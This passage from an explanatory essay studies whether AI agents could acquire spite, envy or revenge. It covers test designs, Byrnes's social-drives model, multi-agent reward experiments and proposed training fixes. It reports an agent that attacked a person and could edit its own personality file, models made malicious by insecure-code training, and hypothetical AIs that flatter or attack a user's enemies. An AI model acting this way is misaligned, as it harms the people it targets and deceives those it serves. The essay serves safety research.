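| Spite | In all eight conditions |
| Envy | In the four where it is behind |
| Revenge | In the four where the other player harmed it |
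| Deterrence | In the two where the other player harmed it and will probably meet it again |

Real results would probably show a mix of motives. Suppose a model that is ahead burns 4% of the time in the one-off game after a random loss, 30% after the other player harms it, and 70% if that player harms it and they will probably meet again. Spite could explain at most the first 4 percentage points, revenge about the next 26, and deterrence about the last 40. If the model burned 6% of the time after a random loss when it was behind, envy would add 2 points.

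A model playing a role could produce the same results as a drive, so researchers would need to test many wordings, including some that give the model a gentle or vindictive character. Using more wordings is better than repeating a few. If burning rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and researchers collect 1,000 decisions per condition, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way with 10 wordings and about 6 with 40.

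To check for recall, researchers could put the same choice into an unfamiliar game. *General Social Agents* (2025) did something similar with new three-player games that weren't in the model's training text. Researchers could also tell the model in some runs that people usually burn in this game, and in others that they rarely do. If its choices changed to match what it was told, it would probably be copying.

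Finally, the model should sometimes have the option of giving up 1 point to destroy nothing. Taking that option is almost certainly a mistake, so if the model did so 3% of the time, burning 4% of the time would be almost no evidence of spite.

### Does it matter if the revenge is only imitated?

The victim suffers the same harm whether the agent is acting on a drive or imitating people. But developers need to know which is the cause to predict where else the agent will do harm, and to stop it.

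Whether a behaviour comes from a drive or from imitation affects how it generalises. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They compare the second case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Similarly, training a model to write about retaliation when a user asks for a revenge story might be harmless, while rewarding unprompted retaliation could teach it to be vengeful in general.

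A stable motive would survive a new prompt, whereas a role may end with the prompt that created it unless the agent carries the role from one task to the next. The agent that attacked Shambaugh could edit its own personality file, so it could have kept playing a combative role without any lasting motive in the underlying model.

The remedy also depends on the cause. Developers can rewrite a prompt that suggests a vengeful role, explain payoffs that a model misreads, or remove the reward for a harmful strategy. If the motive is stable, a new prompt might only hide it. Developers would then have to retrain the model and test it where it had no reason to expect punishment. Lulla and colleagues made models less antisocial by training them on the opposite questionnaire answers, but they started from ordinary models, so they didn't test whether this would work on a model that was already antisocial.

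Imitation can still be harmful. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model does its work by playing the Assistant, so the emotions it gives that character affect the model's behavior. If the Assistant were vengeful in every conversation, developers would have to treat revenge as a stable motive, even if the model had learned it by imitating people.

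## Can an AI be made prosocial without the dangerous drives?

Developers could keep a dangerous drive out of an AI agent by designing rewards that don't include it or by removing whatever in training would teach it. In people, most of these drives seem only weakly tied to kindness, but developers can't learn from that how to build kindness without the drives.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes one way to make an AI prosocial without the dangerous drives. He imagines an AI that learns from rewards, as a human brain does, but whose rewards are written by programmers. He then asks which human social rewards the programmers should copy.

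### One circuit, four motives

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite. Suppose Ana notices Ben. On Byrnes's account, this is roughly what happens next:

1. For a fraction of a second, Ana's brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings. Any feeling that comes to mind is therefore one she associates with Ben.
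2. Part of her brain has learned from her own experience to recognise pleasure and displeasure. It now responds to how Ben seems to feel.
3. If Ana regards Ben as a friend, his pleasure is rewarding and his displeasure is unpleasant. If she regards him as an enemy, it is the other way round.
4. The more important Ben seems to her, the stronger the effect.

A simple formula captures the last two steps:

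Ana's reward = friend-or-enemy setting × Ben's importance × Ben's apparent pleasure

If Ben is in pain, his apparent pleasure might be −3. With an importance of 2, Ana's reward is −6 if he is a friend (+1) and +6 if he is an enemy (−1). The real process would be messier, but in this model compassion and spite differ only in the sign of the friend-or-enemy value.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the circuit's effects into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whom that person is thinking about.

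| How Ana regards Ben | Ben is thinking about something else | Ben is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight with him |

The desire for approval needs no extra mechanism. When Ben makes eye contact with Ana, he is usually thinking about her, so his feelings at that moment are often about her. If his pleasure rewards her at such moments, she learns to want him to like her.

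Byrnes uses "spite" differently from the earlier definition, to mean any wish to see an enemy suffer. This includes revenge, if Ana wants Ben to suffer because he harmed her, and hostility to outsiders, if she wants him to suffer because he belongs to a rival group.

### Fixing the setting at "friend"

Byrnes suggests that programmers could make the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. The AI would then feel sympathy and want approval, but schadenfreude and provocation would never arise. He isn't worried that such an AI would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could stop a bully out of sympathy for the victims, without wanting the bully to suffer.

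The change would not remove every dangerous drive. Byrnes used to think that envy was a social instinct but now sees it as frustrated craving. In his example, watching Sally drink juice reminds someone who loves juice that they have none. They would be just as frustrated if a shortage were the cause, but because Sally triggers the frustration, she starts to seem like an enemy. The change would stop an AI from turning against Sally, but the AI would still want the juice and might take hers.

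The desire to dominate others would also need separate attention. Byrnes thinks people have a drive to be feared, which comes from a different circuit, and he sees no use for it in making AI safe.

Favouritism could also remain, because each person's importance to the AI still varies. Suppose everyone is a friend, but the AI gives its user an importance of 10 and a stranger an importance of 1. It would let the stranger suffer 9 units of pain to spare the user 1. One reader of Byrnes's essay had a similar worry that an AI's concern might fade with geographical or ideological distance, and gave the example of an AI devoted to national security.

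### Does empathy need the missing emotions?

Byrnes himself has a doubt about the proposal, because an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people who had it. In his model, people recognise others' feelings by drawing on their own. He concedes that an AI might therefore need some spite, perhaps at a very low level or only during training.

The damage might be limited, because an AI without spite would still feel pleasure and displeasure and could learn to recognise them in others. It would misread people mainly where its own reaction differed from theirs. For example, it might expect a man to be upset by his rival's injury when he was delighted. People often correct such mistakes when they notice them, and an AI could do the same.

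Another solution would be to let the AI watch videos of people until it formed its own concepts of their emotions. Programmers could then find those concepts inside it and label them, so the AI wouldn't need to feel the emotions itself. But Byrnes sees a dilemma. If programmers keep updating the AI's reactions from labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the reactions may lose their original meaning as the AI's understanding changes.

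Some readers doubt that the two halves of the circuit can be separated. One argued that whatever makes an AI form friendships will probably make it form enmities too, and that the more capable the system, the more it would resist attempts to separate them. The reader gave no evidence for this, and the mouse experiments described earlier suggest that care and aggression can be separated in animals.

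Byrnes thinks people punish dishonesty partly to win approval from those who value honesty. A reader objected that this works only if onlookers already know that people punish what they dislike. Otherwise, punishing a liar wouldn't show that the punisher valued honesty, so nobody would start punishing for the sake of approval.

Byrnes replied that the pattern could start with anger. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth's arguments for sushi threaten to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger shows what a person cares about. Later, Carol, who admires Doris, can win her approval by getting angry at someone who does something Doris dislikes.

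On this account, norm enforcement begins in the half of the circuit that Byrnes wants to leave out. An AI without that half might still enforce norms by planning, since punishing a cheat can protect people it cares about. But it could also learn from people that attacking one person can please another, so an AI that wanted a vindictive user's approval might attack the user's enemies even if it felt no hostility towards them.

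### Why approval is harder to leave out

Byrnes thinks an AI with only sympathy would be worse than one with both drives, even though dropping approval would be the simplest way to avoid that danger. An AI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He relies on approval to make an AI respect what people want for their own lives.

He derives several motives from this one reward. If Ana's friends value honesty, being honest pleases them, so she learns to follow the norm. She can also get a little of the same reward by imagining how pleased they would be, and this becomes pride. Wanting them to think well of her in general is a desire for status. Programmers could not delete the desire for status on its own, because in this model it comes from the same reward as pride and norm-following.

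They might be able to influence which of these motives becomes strongest. Byrnes describes two ways in which Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In one, people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up to impress them. In the other, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire people who share his taste, and takes pride in being like them.

Byrnes worries that an AI that began by trying to impress people would learn to look good rather than be good. He would prefer to give it a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. It might then come to admire people who seek the truth and share it, and take pride in doing so itself. Such an AI would tell people unwelcome truths instead of flattering them.

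This is his favourite plan, though he also writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He acknowledges that it is a convoluted way to make an AI honest. The sympathy must also be strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else, and nobody knows how strong that is.

### Who counts as a person, and who can object?

An AI built this way would also have to apply its sympathy to the right beings. People have innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, which help them recognise other people. Byrnes thinks programmers could build similar detectors with ordinary machine learning. If the detectors missed some people, the AI might be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. If they were too sensitive, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

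Even accurate detectors might not be enough, because sympathy makes other people's suffering unpleasant and so rewards ignoring it. Someone can look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, treat them as an enemy, decide they don't matter, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Fixing the setting at "friend" would only prevent them from treating the sufferer as an enemy. Byrnes thinks people keep helping partly because they want to see themselves as compassionate, which is another reason to keep the drive for approval.

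Extreme power could weaken that motive too, as the pessimist in Byrnes's debate warned. Byrnes says he is honest partly because he imagines getting caught in a lie and feeling ashamed, and a very powerful AI might have no reason to fear getting caught.

However, Byrnes also notices that he dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he is happy to disagree with people openly when he expects them to be annoyed. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest. He thinks such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. An AI might also follow society's norms while gradually changing them to suit its other goals.

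### How strong is the evidence?

Byrnes is confident about some of the general principles, but he calls the brain circuit he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the cells that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting, though he suggests they are probably in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. He has found studies in which rats help each other, but none showing that they plan to hurt rats they dislike.

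The model is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on how people come to like and admire each other, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

Byrnes's model is also hard to test. One reader suggested measuring people's facial muscles while they thought about a rival's good and bad qualities in turn, to see whether admiration and hostility can occur together. Byrnes answered that he could easily explain either result, because nobody knows exactly what a participant is thinking or how expressions relate to the circuit. He may be right about the experiment, but if his model fits either result, neither would give it much support.

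An AI designer needs to know only how agents with such rewards would behave, not whether the model is right about brains. Developers can't test this directly in today's language models, which have no friend-or-enemy setting to fix. In simpler learning agents, researchers can see what happens when they write social motives directly into a reward.

### Agents with built-in envy and guilt

In an early experiment of this kind, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula for agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents moved around a simple video game collecting apples worth 1 point each. At every step, an agent's reward was

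apples just collected − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which it is ahead

The agents compared running totals of rewards, in which older rewards gradually counted for less. Hughes and colleagues describe the α term as a simple model of envy and the β term as a simple model of guilt.

The best results came with α, the weight on being behind, set to 5 and β, the weight on being ahead, set to 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. Each of the four is 8 behind the leader and level with the rest, an average of 2 behind, so it loses 10 points at every step. The leader is 8 ahead of everyone and loses 0.4. The four therefore have a strong incentive to bring the leader down, which they could do by firing a beam that imposed a fine.

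Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms in two games where selfish agents fail to cooperate.

| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of guilt | Effect of envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Leaving the apples to clean the water supply they need | More cooperation, if enough agents feel it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Leaving some apples so that more will grow | Small improvement when all five agents feel it | Much larger improvement, even when only one agent feels it |

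Guilt worked without punishment, by making it less rewarding for agents to get ahead while others did the work. Envy worked by making agents fine those who took too many apples, though the fines were wasteful. Both also made learning easier, because the penalty for inequality comes immediately, while the damage from taking too many apples comes later, when few grow back.

These results don't show that cooperation needs envy. The formulas in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) explain why guilt can be enough, and why envy can even get in the way. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. With a guilt weight of g, this outcome is worth

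(1 − g) × 90 + g × 10 = 90 − 80g

Mutual cooperation is worth 65, so a player who expects cooperation prefers to cooperate if g is above about 0.31. With an envy weight of e, being the only cooperator is worth

(1 + e) × 10 − e × 90 = 10 − 80e

Envy therefore makes being exploited worse for a player without making mutual cooperation more attractive. In a single round, a player with g = 0.5 and no envy cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that its partner will. If it also has e = 0.5, it must be more than 79% sure.

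Envy helps only when players can use it to discourage selfishness, as they could in Harvest. Even then, the envy term penalises an agent for being behind, whatever the reason. An envious agent would have the same incentive to fine a neighbour that was ahead through skill or better starting land as one that was ahead through greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) takes up this problem by testing envy and guilt terms in games where agents are in unequal positions.

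### Later agents

Researchers still use the 2018 agents for comparison, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). But those agents had an unrealistic advantage, because they could see how much reward the others were getting.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used those predictions to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. People recognise feelings in a similar way in Byrnes's model. The agents still saw each other's observations and actions during training.

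Mohamed and colleagues tested several social terms in three games. Some agents had envy and guilt, while others had a purely benevolent term that rewarded them when the others did well. The best of these agents did better than selfish ones in all three games, and in two they matched agents that could see the others' true rewards. The benevolent term worked better when it influenced how strongly the agent learned from each action than when the researchers added it to the reward. So benevolence can support cooperation without envy, but the result may depend on how developers implement it.

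A group's total could be high even when one agent got almost nothing. This often happened in the most productive groups, because one agent did the unrewarded work while the others benefited. In one game, the researchers spread this work around by giving agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier rounds.

The method also has a weakness that matters for AI agents dealing with people. In the main experiments, all the agents wanted the same things, so each could judge what was good for the others by its own preferences. An agent that did this with people might give them what it would want in their place instead of what they want. Byrnes expects a sympathetic AI to make the same mistake if it pays too little attention to how people differ from it.

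### Changing what training rewards

Developers of language models can't remove envy just by setting its weight in the reward to zero, because their models may learn envy without anyone writing it into the reward. Macé and colleagues therefore propose changes to training that would make spite less useful to learn.

One is to select agents on absolute rather than relative performance. As explained earlier, giving up 1 point to destroy 5 of a rival's costs an agent a point under the first rule but gives it a lead of 4 under the second. If the agent can't tell which rule applies, and a share k of training games reward the lead, the average gain from doing harm is

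4k − (1 − k) = 5k − 1

Harm raises an agent's average reward once more than 20% of the games reward its lead over the other agent. Macé and colleagues also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others. If every game adds w times the other agent's score to the reward, the threshold rises to 20% plus w, or 30% when w = 0.1. An agent that could tell the games apart might still learn to do harm in those that reward a lead.

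Macé and colleagues would also remove games like Chicken and replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. But some competition may be worth keeping for safety. In a method called debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot their mistakes.

They would also filter vengeful examples out of the data that a model learns to imitate, and tell the people who provide demonstrations not to retaliate needlessly. This is different from removing every story about revenge, which might leave the model unable to predict it, much as Byrnes fears that an AI without spite might misread spiteful people.

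The hardest part is to let agents deter others without teaching them to enjoy harm. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by punishing an offender but avoids a later loss of 3 if the two meet again. If they always meet again in training, an agent that wants revenge and one that only wants to deter both gain 2 points by punishing, so training rewards them equally. If half the games end straight after the offence, the vengeful agent gains only 0.5 points on average, while the agent that only wants to deter gains 1 because it doesn't punish when the game is about to end. Training would then favour deterrence, provided that agents could tell when a game was about to end.

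Developers could also search for situations that provoke an agent and penalise it for responding with spite. This would help with threats that agents rarely carry out, which ordinary training may never correct. But developers would need reliable tests to tell spite from reasonable punishment, and Macé and colleagues say these do not yet exist.

Some of these changes could require few resources, but they are untested proposals. Macé and colleagues recognise that developers would want evidence that the changes don't make their systems less competitive, for example by making them easier to exploit.

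### Does good character carry over?

Any method developers use has to work in situations that training didn't cover. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

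By contrast, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, they did better on the test but not in separate audits. Similarly, a model trained on money-burning games until it stopped burning money might learn what to do in those games and still take revenge elsewhere.

Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

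Both can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over and others didn't. Their evidence comes from controlled experiments, but on older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey's assessment is broader and more recent, but it is a summary of the team's experience rather than an experiment. Together, they suggest that developers can sometimes teach a model good behaviour that extends beyond its training, but shouldn't assume they have succeeded.

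Neither source settles whether training can remove spite, envy or revenge. Results with other models are further reason for caution. When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness, it wrote more forgivingly but often acted less forgivingly. Lulla and colleagues needed only a few dozen questionnaire answers to make models endorse more unjustified harm in moral dilemmas. Bad character may spread more easily than good, although the experiments differ too much to compare directly.

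To find out, developers could train a model on advice about forgiveness and fair punishment, but not on any economic games. They could then give it the eight-condition money-burning test described earlier. If the model burned less money than it did before the training, they could test it again in long tasks with other agents, where it would have more reasons and more ways to retaliate.
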